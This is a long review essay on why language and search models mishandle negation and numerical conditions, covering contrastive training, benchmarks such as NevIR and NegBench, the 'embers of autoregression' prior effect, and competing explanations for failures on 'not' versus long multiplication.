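Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that their result means either that language models are not distributional models, or that distributional models can learn exact meanings that linguists thought such models could not learn.

The researchers find no good reason to exclude language models from the class of distributional models. Small size has never been part of the definition, and the standard reviews define distributional models by how they learn, not by their internal design. Everyone accepts word2vec as distributional, even though it predicts words instead of counting them. Instruction training only changes which text a model learns from. Training on people's preferences is a harder case, but in early discussions of distributional models, "context" could include social situations and goals. A model that used a hidden calculator would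 not count as distributional. The researchers could not rule this out for the GPT models, but they report the same trend in open models.

The argument about preferences stretches the idea of distributional learning too far. If a reward for a correct answer counts as part of a word's context, almost any learning from experience is distributional, and the claim that meaning can be learned from distributions no longer excludes much. It is safer to apply the label to pretrained models, which learn only from text. But these models did worst in the experiment, and the small ones showed no advantage on exact expressions, so the experiment supports the second option less than it first appears to. Zhou and colleagues' finding that "not" shifts pretrained models' scores in the right direction supports it better.

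*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that distributional semantics is insufficient to explain language models and proposes inferential semantics, which defines a word's meaning by the inferences it supports. The two approaches can be compatible, because distributional semantics can describe the data a model learns from while inferential semantics describes what it learns. If text written by truthful speakers contains evidence of which sentences entail others, a model could learn the inferences a word supports from word distributions.

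*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It argues that language models process some language in a nearly discrete way, close to manipulating symbols, though it acknowledges that its definition of "nearly discrete" is fuzzy. On this view, a system that learns from graded statistics can still learn something like a rule.

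This makes the second option more plausible, at least in a modest form. Vectors built from word counts probably could not contain an exact rule for "more than half", but a language model could learn from text to make comparisons such as 234 with half of 500.

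## Negation and numbers in text and image search

A chatbot asked whether 234 is more than half of 500 processes both numbers together. Most search models instead encode each query and each document separately as a single vector, so a condition such as "without a pool" or "under $200" can affect the ranking only if the query's vector preserves it.

### Contrastive training

A search engine of this kind computes a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, the engine computes the query's vector and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to it. This is fast enough for very large collections, but *MetaEncoder* (2026) points out that the same query vector then has to work for every candidate. Image search often works the same way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for captions, and both produce vectors in the same space.

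These models learn by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The model receives a batch of queries with their matching documents, and the other documents in the batch serve as wrong answers. For each query, training tries to raise

P(match) = e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ)

Here s₊ is the query's similarity to its matching document, the sum covers every document in the batch, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences. Suppose the query is "hotels without a pool" and the model currently gives these invented similarities:

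| Document | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| The hotel has no pool | 0.80 |
| The hotel has a heated pool | 0.81 |
| any document on another subject | 0.10 |

With τ = 0.05, a batch containing the first document and 255 on other subjects gives P(match) = 99.98%. The model learns almost nothing from this example, although it would rank the hotel with the heated pool first. Adding that hotel to the batch lowers P(match) to 45%, and training would then push the two documents apart. Random batches rarely contain such close opposites, so a model can do very well in training by matching topics, even if it gives "hotels with a pool" and "hotels without a pool" almost the same vector. Negation is also rare in the data. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), it occurs in at most 0.7% of the captions used to train image models.

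### Documents that differ by a negation

In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) collected 2,556 pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation. In one pair, both paragraphs are about steel replacing nickel in coins, but one excludes the United States and Canada and the other includes them. One query is for countries that replaced nickel, and the other is for countries that did not. Each query fits only one paragraph, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. Three people did this without error on ten sample pairs.

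Random ranking would score 25%. A model that ignores negation would prefer the same paragraph for both queries and score 0%, so a score below 25% usually means that the model overlooked the negation, not that it reversed it. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models:

| How the model works | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
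|---|---|---|---|
| one vector per text | 6.5% | 39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| one vector per token | 12.8% | 19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
| reads query and document together | 24.9% | 65.2% | Jina reranker v2 |
| language model that orders a list | 11.4% | 77.3% | o3-mini |

GritLM was the only single-vector model to beat random ranking. ColBERT keeps a vector for every token, matches each query token with the most similar document token, and adds up the similarities. In the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected, a negation word in the document was never ColBERTv1's best match for a query token, so it had no direct effect on the score.

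Query writers could not use words that occurred in only one of the two paragraphs. This removed the easiest clues, so these scores do not measure how often ordinary searches fail.

### Reading the query and document together

A cross-encoder puts the query and the document into one text, so attention can connect "without" in the query to "heated pool" in the document before the model produces a score. Most models in the table differ in many other ways, but these two comparisons match models closely in size and training data:

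| | One vector per text | Reads both together |
|---|---|---|
| RocketQA v2, 85 million parameters | 7.8% | 22.4% |
| RepLlama and RankLlama, 7 billion | 13.0% | 31.6% |

This is good evidence that compressing each text separately loses information about negation. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) found a similar gap on another task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Single-vector models improved from 72.5 to 81.5 as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the smallest cross-encoder scored 83.0.

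Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because both cross-encoders in the matched comparisons were still close to chance. Their training data, MS MARCO, is a large collection of real search queries with little negation. Weller and colleagues found that cross-encoders trained on entailment, where negation is more common, generally did better. A single vector can also preserve more information about negation than most search models' vectors do. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), the only single-vector model that handled negation well was Sentence-T5, which was trained for similarity of meaning instead of search.

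Cross-encoders have to process every document again for each query, so search engines normally use them only to reorder a short list from a faster method. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested this arrangement on 1,363 NevIR pairs. A combination of three fast methods ranked both queries correctly in 10.8% of pairs. Reordering its top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with BGE, a small cross-encoder, and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, a language model that reasoned before grading each passage from 0 to 4. (The test required the fast methods to find both passages first, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

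When Qwen gave the two passages different grades, the order was right 92% of the time. In 27% of cases it gave them the same grade, usually a 4, so the fast methods' order decided the result. Qwen graded each passage separately, which may have made the decisive difference between them easier to miss. It took about six and a half hours of computing, while BGE took about six minutes, although the workloads were not identical.

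### Captions about what is missing

The main test for images is NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples that Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. In one task, the model must find the image that matches a query such as "a beach with no people". CLIP put the right photograph in its top five for 54.8% of ordinary captions from the COCO collection and 48.0% of captions with an added negation. The small drop is weak evidence that CLIP understands negation, because a model that ignores "no people" can still find the beach.

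The second task is to choose one of four captions, so guessing would score 25%. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption described something as present, but only 3% of the time when it described something as absent. For a photograph of a cat, the correct caption might be "This image does not include a dog", and a wrong one "This image does not include a cat". A model that ignores "not" will choose the caption with "cat", so we would expect it to score near zero. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

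Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that contrastive training can teach a model to ignore an unwanted object but not to penalise it. To illustrate, suppose two photographs both have a value of 0.7 for "hotel", and the second also has 0.5 for "pool". The query "hotels without a pool" gives "hotel" a weight of 0.8. The score is the sum of each value times its weight:

| Query's weight for "pool" | Hotel without a pool | Hotel with a pool |
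|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.6 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Only a negative weight for "pool" ranks the photographs correctly. But photographs that match this query contain no pool, so their value for "pool" is 0 and the weight does not affect their score. Pulling matching pairs together therefore does not push the weight below 0. Because the query's vector has a fixed length, matching pairs score highest when the weight for "pool" is 0 and all of the length goes to other features. Widdows's "rock NOT music" operation also reduces the weight for "music" only to 0.

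The proof covers only half of contrastive training. The other half, which pushes the query away from photographs with pools, could make the weight negative. Kim and colleagues reply that this would mostly teach the model the same response to "without" for every object, but they derive this from a very simplified text encoder. They have identified a real obstacle, but their claim that the failure is inherent in single vectors is too strong.

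They also built a harder search test, COCO-Confusion, in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. Nine models of different sizes scored between 61.1 and 63.2, where 100 means all the correct images came first. Removing the unwanted object's direction from CLIP's query vector raised its score from 63.2 to 73.2, and adding a penalty for images that resembled the unwanted object raised it to 82.8.

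CLIP's caption vectors contain some information about negation. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that pairs of captions such as "a dog" and "no dog" ranked images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. For "no dog", an image without a dog outscored an image with one only 11.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when they removed the part of the caption's vector that pointed in the object's direction, the rest ordered the images correctly 68% of the time. Negation pushed the scores in the right direction but too weakly, as it did in language models that answered "frog" after "not an amphibian". Applying Asher and Bhar's 1 − p rule to the score for "dog" gave the right order 88.7% of the time.

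### Whether 20% is over 15%

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, ran a similar test with numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The question's vector should be closer to that of the answer that meets the condition. Thirteen embedding models, tested on 18 number formats, averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did best on decimals such as 0.8, at about 62%, and were at chance on four-digit whole numbers.

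The models did much better on questions with "above" than on questions with "below". A model that always chose the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, averaging 50%. The gap therefore suggests that the models partly responded to the size of the number while overlooking the comparison word, much as they overlook "without".

The topic also seems to outweigh the number in a text's vector. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the vectors for neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1. Models generally did better when the questions had less context, as in "Which number is above 200?"

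To test whether the vectors contain the numbers, the researchers trained a probe and measured its accuracy with adjusted R², where 1 should mean perfect prediction. They report scores from 1.01 to 4.98 and conclude that numbers are easier to read from the older models. But scores above 1 indicate that the adjustment has failed, which happens when vectors have more entries than there are test sentences. Worse predictions then get higher scores. If there were 300 test sentences, reversing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for most of the largest models and below zero for two of the older ones. The large models' vectors probably contain the numbers, but cosine similarity makes little use of them.

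There is much less evidence on whether joint reading helps with numbers. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) compares search methods on FinQuant, a collection of news sentences with queries containing numerical conditions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant sentences rank near the top. GPT-4o-mini, which graded each sentence against the query, scored 0.36, compared with 0.30 for ordinary ColBERT and 0.50 for ColBERT trained on this task. GPT-4o-mini had no such training and could only reorder sentences that another method had found, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether joint reading helps.

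### Gains and losses from retraining

The obvious remedy is to train on the close opposites that random batches lack, as Van den Elsen and colleagues did with NevIR's training pairs. A single-vector model improved from 11.1% to 50.1%, and a cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, from 34.9% to 71.3%. Both became worse at ordinary search. The table compares the versions that did best on NevIR with versions chosen for their average performance on both tasks. An MS MARCO score of 1 would mean that a relevant passage always came first.

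| Model and selection | NevIR | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| single vector, best on NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| single vector, balanced | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| MonoT5-base, best on NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| MonoT5-base, balanced | 71.6% | 0.30 |

Stopping training at a better point therefore avoided much of the damage, with little or no loss in performance on NevIR. Of the four types of model retrained, only the cross-encoder also improved on ExcluIR, a set of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The others may have learned NevIR's style more than negation.

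A ranker trained only on opposite passages can also place the right passage below many others in the collection. Bian and colleagues trained a small ranker on only the two passages in each pair. It put the right passage above its opposite in 56.6% of queries, compared with 52.3% for the fast methods, but the right passage's average position fell from 4th to 92nd.

For images, Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on about 70 million artificial captions, many with negation. Its accuracy on the four-caption COCO task rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, while its performance on ordinary search hardly changed. A version trained only on the search-style captions found the right image for 57.8% of negated queries, up from 48.0%. But extra training on the same images with their original captions raised the figure to 54.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the negated captions.

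Alshehri and colleagues tested the version trained on all 70 million captions. For "no dog" and similar queries, it ranked an image without the object first only 12.7% of the time, hardly better than before. It had also become worse at choosing between "or" and "and", with accuracy falling to 19.3% from 42.0% for the original CLIP. In these tests, if a photograph showed a car but no bicycle, the correct choice was "car or bicycle" rather than "car and bicycle".

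Training on numbers involves a similar trade-off. Fujimaki and Kato trained ColBERT on sentences that met or violated a numerical condition and increased the weight of important numbers in the query. This raised its FinQuant score from 0.50 to 0.59 but lowered its MS MARCO score from 0.376 to 0.268. Mixing in ordinary search examples brought the MS MARCO score back to 0.356 with almost no loss on FinQuant. Some of the improvement may have come from matching units, such as dollars with dollars, because one part of the training worked just as well when it rewarded those matches as when it rewarded numbers that met the condition.

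Several methods from 2026 avoid these losses by leaving the vectors unchanged and applying the negation when they compute the scores. For text, *E-SENS* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of documents that match the excluded content. This also works when a company offers its embedding model only as a closed service. Such methods have to identify what the query excludes. In Alshehri and colleagues' version, a language model does this, and if it misses the "no", the search uses the original similarity score.

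## Whether failures on negation and arithmetic share a cause

Search models overlook "without" and "over 15%" for much the same reason, since contrastive training mostly rewards them for matching topics. It is less clear whether language models have one weakness or two when they answer "Madrid" to a question that excludes it and also get long multiplications wrong. At least five explanations are possible, and they make different predictions:

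| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Missing signal: text lacks the evidence that a model would need | Models trained only on text fail, whatever their size |
| Rarity: the evidence exists, but people seldom write negated facts or long sums | More examples fix the failures |
| Competition: the model has learned the operation, but a strong association outweighs it | Wrong answers are familiar ones, especially where the association is strong |
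| Difficulties specific to numbers: split digits, carrying and many steps | Accuracy depends on the length of the numbers and how the model splits them, and "not" is unaffected |
| Training objective: learning to predict text rewards plausible answers over correct ones | Accuracy depends on how probable the right answer is as text, even if only one answer is possible |

The training objective is the main candidate for a common cause, because every language model learns by predicting text and the explanation could apply to any task.

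### Embers of autoregression

Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this training still affects a model when someone uses it for a task that has nothing to do with predicting text. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, which is how probable the output is as text before the model considers the input. P(input | output) measures how well the output fits the input. If a task has only one right answer, every wrong answer should have a fit of zero, and the prior should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so some wrong answers get a fit above zero, and the prior then affects which answer the model chooses.

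GPT-4, for example, counted a list of 29 letters and answered 30. Suppose its rough count gives 29 a fit of 0.6 and 30 a fit of 0.3, and their priors are 0.01 and 0.05 because people write "30" more often. Multiplying fit by prior gives 0.006 for 29 and 0.015 for 30, so the model answers 30. With a careful count, the fits might be 0.98 and 0.01. The products would then be 0.0098 and 0.0005, and the model would answer 29 even with the same priors.

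McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, when the task is common, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks: two ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing a list, swapping articles with the words before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, applying a linear function, multiplying three-digit numbers, and giving people's birthdays. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". These are some of GPT-4's results:

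| What varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | decode a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence: 51% | scrambled words: 13% |
| output | reverse a list of words | ordinary sentence: 97% | scrambled words: 53% |
| output | swap articles | ordinary sentence: 83% | scrambled words: 2% |
| output | form an acronym | common word: 76% | rare word: 67% |
| task | decode a shift cipher | shift of 1: 82% | shift of 2: 2% |
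| task | join letters from a list of words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| task | sort words | alphabetical: 80% | reverse: 32% |
| task | apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| input | encode with a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence: 21% | scrambled words: 11% |
| input | give a birthday | famous person: 99% | obscure person: 23% |

GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but below 3% on all the others, even though a shift of 2 is no harder in principle than a shift of 1 or 3. People often use a shift of 1 to explain ciphers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4's errors also tended towards plausible text. When the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it changed "owl" to "own".

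The evidence on arithmetic is more limited. The function (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have memorised some answers. McCoy and colleagues tried to limit this in a further test by using unusual temperatures above 500 degrees. Both models tested did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they also improved when it began with an uninformative sentence about returning an answer. For multiplication, the researchers varied only how they wrote the numbers. GPT-4 got 46% right with digits and 17% with words in alternating capitals. This shows that GPT-4 is sensitive to how numbers are written, but it does not test whether products that are more common in text are easier to compute.

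*Embers of Autoregression* does not test negation. Its review mentions negation as a difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning, which it lists separately from sensitivity to probability. The paper's theory could cover failures on both negation and long multiplication, but its experiments do not show that the theory explains either.

### Whether the effect persists in later models

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Accuracy was significantly higher for more probable answers in all but two of the comparisons. The gap between the two linear functions was significant in three of the five models. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, although its accuracy still spiked at a shift of 13.

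OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that this only partly removed the effect. When decoding a shift cipher, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to generate more tokens before giving an improbable answer. Whether a task was common or rare had a much weaker effect. That effect reappeared when the researchers made sorting and decoding harder. o1 also used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than the first letters, even though it was almost always right.

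o1, the first reasoning model, had similar accuracy on the common and rare linear functions and used almost the same number of tokens for each. These functions had provided the only direct evidence that performance on arithmetic depends on how common the task is, and the effect did not appear in o1. The test may have been too easy to reveal a small difference.

Other work found similar effects in ciphers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded every ordinary word with a shift of 3 but only 28% of random strings. With a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%. *CipherBank* (2025) also reports that models generally decrypt familiar, structured text better. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved results by automatically writing instructions for a task, and the gains were larger for rare shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining what to do when a shift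 runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models had trouble with rare shifts partly because they lacked a reliable procedure, not only because the prior favoured other answers.

Models have become much better at simple counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of 3,000 attempts without reasoning and in 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test did not compare common and rare answers, but its results leave little room for a difference between them on easy tasks.

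### Reducing the influence of the prior

If the prior causes an error, a model should improve when it relies less on the prior. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and by retraining the model a small amount. The retraining examples never included the test answers, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

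| | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| with the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| after retraining one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about how to count, so the model must already have been able to count better than its first answers suggested. Retraining is harder to interpret because it can also teach the task. But after retraining, the model no longer did best on round numbers, and its accuracy fell as the list got longer, as we would expect if it was counting.

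Retraining helped much less with two tasks on which the researchers expected the prior to have little effect: multiplying three-digit numbers, where nearly every answer is rare in text, and writing out a letter a given number of times. This is the most direct evidence that failures in multiplication have a different cause from failures in counting. It is not conclusive, because a few thousand examples may be enough to teach a cipher but not multiplication. The researchers also did not report how the added instruction affected multiplication, and they did not test negation.

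### Common digits in wrong answers

A whole product may be too rare to have a meaningful prior, but its digits are not. In many collections of numbers, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They then gave six models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models still wrote small digits too often, and in Mistral 7B the first wrong digit of an answer was even more likely to be small. One model answered 161 instead of 16 when dividing 5,856 by 366.

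Shao and colleagues compare this to a model that includes apples when someone asks for red fruits other than apples. In both cases, something common in the training text appears where the task rules it out. This is a good argument for a common cause, but their own intervention suggests that the cause accounts for few arithmetic errors. In four models, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. This corrected the answers to between 0.18% and 5.05% of all problems, depending on the model and task, but also made some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points.

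In Mistral 7B's answers to root-finding problems, the digit 1 originally made up 21.6% of the digits. The intervention cut this to 10.7%, close to the 10% that correct answers would contain, but accuracy stayed below 1%. The preference for 1 seems to influence which wrong digit a model writes more than whether it makes a mistake.

Negation seems different here. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the correction that "not" makes in cases where Gemma had failed, the model stopped repeating its original answer in about four of ten. Most of its new answers required no long calculation, because any other city would be correct. But strong associations may not explain all failures of negation either. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), GPT-2 Small failed on every negated sentence about capitals, where it would have learned strong associations, and on 25% of those about driving vehicles.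 It also failed on every negated sentence about what someone likes, although a person's likes are rarely well-known facts.

### How rare the examples are

People seldom write down what everyone already knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives examples from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme: writers may not mention that grass is green, and the news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that Paris is not the capital of Spain, so we expect such sentences to be rare too.

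Negation itself is common, however. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports that 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contain it, counting words such as "impossible" and "deny" as well as "not". This makes it hard to accept the suggestion in *Language models are not naysayers* that models struggle because their training text contains too little negation. The suggestion is more plausible for image models. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) found only about 865 captions with negation in Flickr30K, a large collection of photographs with five captions each. Photographs with any such captions usually had just one, so people describing the same photograph rarely agreed that an absence was worth mentioning.

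A model may also see plenty of negation in training but rarely need it to answer correctly. In seven of the eight language benchmarks that Hossain and colleagues examined, at most 16% of sentences contained negation, and it often made no difference to the answer. On QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, removing the negation left the correct label unchanged in 97.7% of the cases they checked. RoBERTa, trained on these data, scored 0.92 on such cases and 0.67 on those where the negation mattered. But the share of unimportant negations poorly predicted the size of the drop. Scores fell by 24% on one benchmark where 45% of negations were unimportant and by 21% on another where 97% were.

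Negations and long multiplications are both rare in text, but reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already know, cannot be the common cause. Long multiplications are rare because there are too many to write down. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ ordered pairs of 15-digit numbers, so almost none of their products can appear in any realistic amount of text.

More examples do not reliably solve either problem. Kassner and Schütze's model still failed on most new sentences after training on equal numbers of positive and negated ones. Kreitner and colleagues' model with up to three digits per token still got most multiplications wrong after training on 30 million examples. Larger models can overcome some gaps in text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that very large models could overcome some effects of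 reporting bias when judging the typical colours of objects.

### One operation and many steps

The main reason to doubt that failures on negation and arithmetic share a cause is that arithmetic can require many more steps. To answer "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", a model needs to know that Madrid is the capital and then exclude it. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit multiplications, and many of the later steps depend on earlier carries.

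Because of this difference, a model can often fail at long multiplication even if it rarely gets a single step wrong. If it gets each product of two digits right 99.7% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 225 right only 51% of the time, and errors in carrying would lower this further. By contrast, if a model knows the facts but gets half of its simple negated questions wrong, it fails to apply the negation about half the time.

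The errors also look different. When "not" is added to a question, models give the same answer as before, whereas GPT-5's wrong answers to multiplication problems were good estimates of the correct products rather than other numbers common in its training data.

Still, the contrast is between typical test questions, not between negation and arithmetic themselves. "7 × 8" takes one step, while a sentence with several nested negations takes more. The networks that Langedijk and colleagues trained had trouble applying "not" to another operator, even in short formulas. Negation could therefore have its own difficulties that involve neither familiar facts nor many steps.

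### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the five explanations with five results. "Support" means the explanation leads us to expect the result, "conflict" means the result would be surprising if the explanation were the main one, and "silent" means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| | Models answer "Madrid" after "not" | Pretrained models shift scores the right way after "not" | GPT-4 does better on the Celsius formula | Long products fail without written steps | Single-digit tokens help multiplication |
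|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | support | conflict | silent | silent | silent |
| Rarity | support | silent | support | support | conflict |
| Competition | support | support | silent | silent | silent |
| Difficulties of numbers | silent | silent | conflict | support | support |
| Training objective | support | silent | support | silent | conflict |

The models that Kreitner and colleagues compared differed only in how they represented numbers, so neither the rarity of examples nor the training objective can explain why single-digit tokens help so much with multiplication. The Celsius result conflicts with the explanation based on the difficulties of numbers, because both formulas need the same kind of calculation. Competition best explains the results on negation, but it explains little about long products. The difficulties of numbers do explain those, though they have no bearing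 on "not".

A lack of evidence in text is the weakest explanation for the two failures, because text clearly contains some evidence about both negation and numerals. Zhou and colleagues' models learned only from text, and "not" nearly always shifted their scores in the right direction. The numerals up to 999 also have distinct distributions. Text might still lack enough evidence for a fully reliable rule.

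### Studies that involve both abilities

*SciTrek* (2025) combines negation with numerical reasoning over long collections of scientific articles. Seven of 13 models correctly answered fewer than 5% of its 132 test questions containing negation, and none exceeded 19%. Most of these questions also required working out relations between articles, and no model answered more than 6.4% of those correctly. The paper concludes that negation adds to the difficulty of relational reasoning instead of being an independent problem. But the low scores do not show how much negation contributed, because a model can fail these questions in many ways. In a sample of questions that every model failed, the most common error was miscounting an article's references and then reasoning correctly from the wrong number.

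Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% of two-digit additions correctly in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test but only 50.5% of the negated prompts in Zhou and colleagues' test. This gap suggests separate causes, but only weakly, because the tests differed in format and Zhou and colleagues chose negated prompts that had a strong competing answer.

A remedy that helped with both problems would be stronger evidence of a shared cause, but most remedies are too specific to test this. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses further pretraining aimed at negation, and single-digit tokens change how a model handles numbers. The PaLM and GPT-5 results showed that written reasoning helps with both, but it may do so for different reasons. With a negated question, writing down the answer to the question without the negation makes that answer easier to exclude. In multiplication, written steps let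 the model store partial results. Pen and paper likewise help people with many tasks that are hard for largely unrelated reasons.

### The case for each side

The best argument for a common cause is that a language model always combines what it computes from the input with what is common in text, and relies more on what is common when the computation is weak. This describes both a model that answers "Madrid" because its correction for "not" is too small and one that writes a 1 because its computation of the next digit is inconclusive. It also explains why reasoning models improved so much while remaining sensitive to probability.

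The argument is convincing but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the result from the input was weak. When a model fails on "not", it usually has the relevant fact and a working operation but gives the operation too little weight, whereas when it fails on a long product, it usually has no correct answer to give more weight to. For about three quarters of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong multiplications, a probe could not find the correct result in any layer. It therefore seems more likely that the two kinds of failure have separate main causes and that the prior makes some errors worse in both cases.

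An experiment could test this by varying the number of steps and the strength of the competing answer independently, in the same models:

| | Weak competing answer | Strong competing answer |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | exclude an invented word that the prompt has just defined | name a city that is not the capital of Spain |
| Many steps | multiply two long numbers | apply (9/5)x + 31 to a common temperature |

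The answers to the last task differ by only 1 from Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversions, so a model that relies on familiar answers should often be wrong by exactly 1. Researchers could first measure which answers a model tends to give when it has no evidence, as *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does with specially designed shift ciphers. They could then add the instruction not to rely on prior knowledge.

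If the prior is the main cause of both failures, the instruction should help with long products as well as with Madrid, and wrong products should consist largely of digits that the model tends to produce regardless of the problem. If the causes are separate, the instruction should help mainly with the tasks on the right, while single-digit tokens and written partial results should help mainly with those in the bottom row. Another useful test would be to train one model only on negation and test its multiplication, and to train another only on multiplication and test its handling of negation. If both improved more than they would after the same amount of unrelated training, that would be strong evidence for a common cause.
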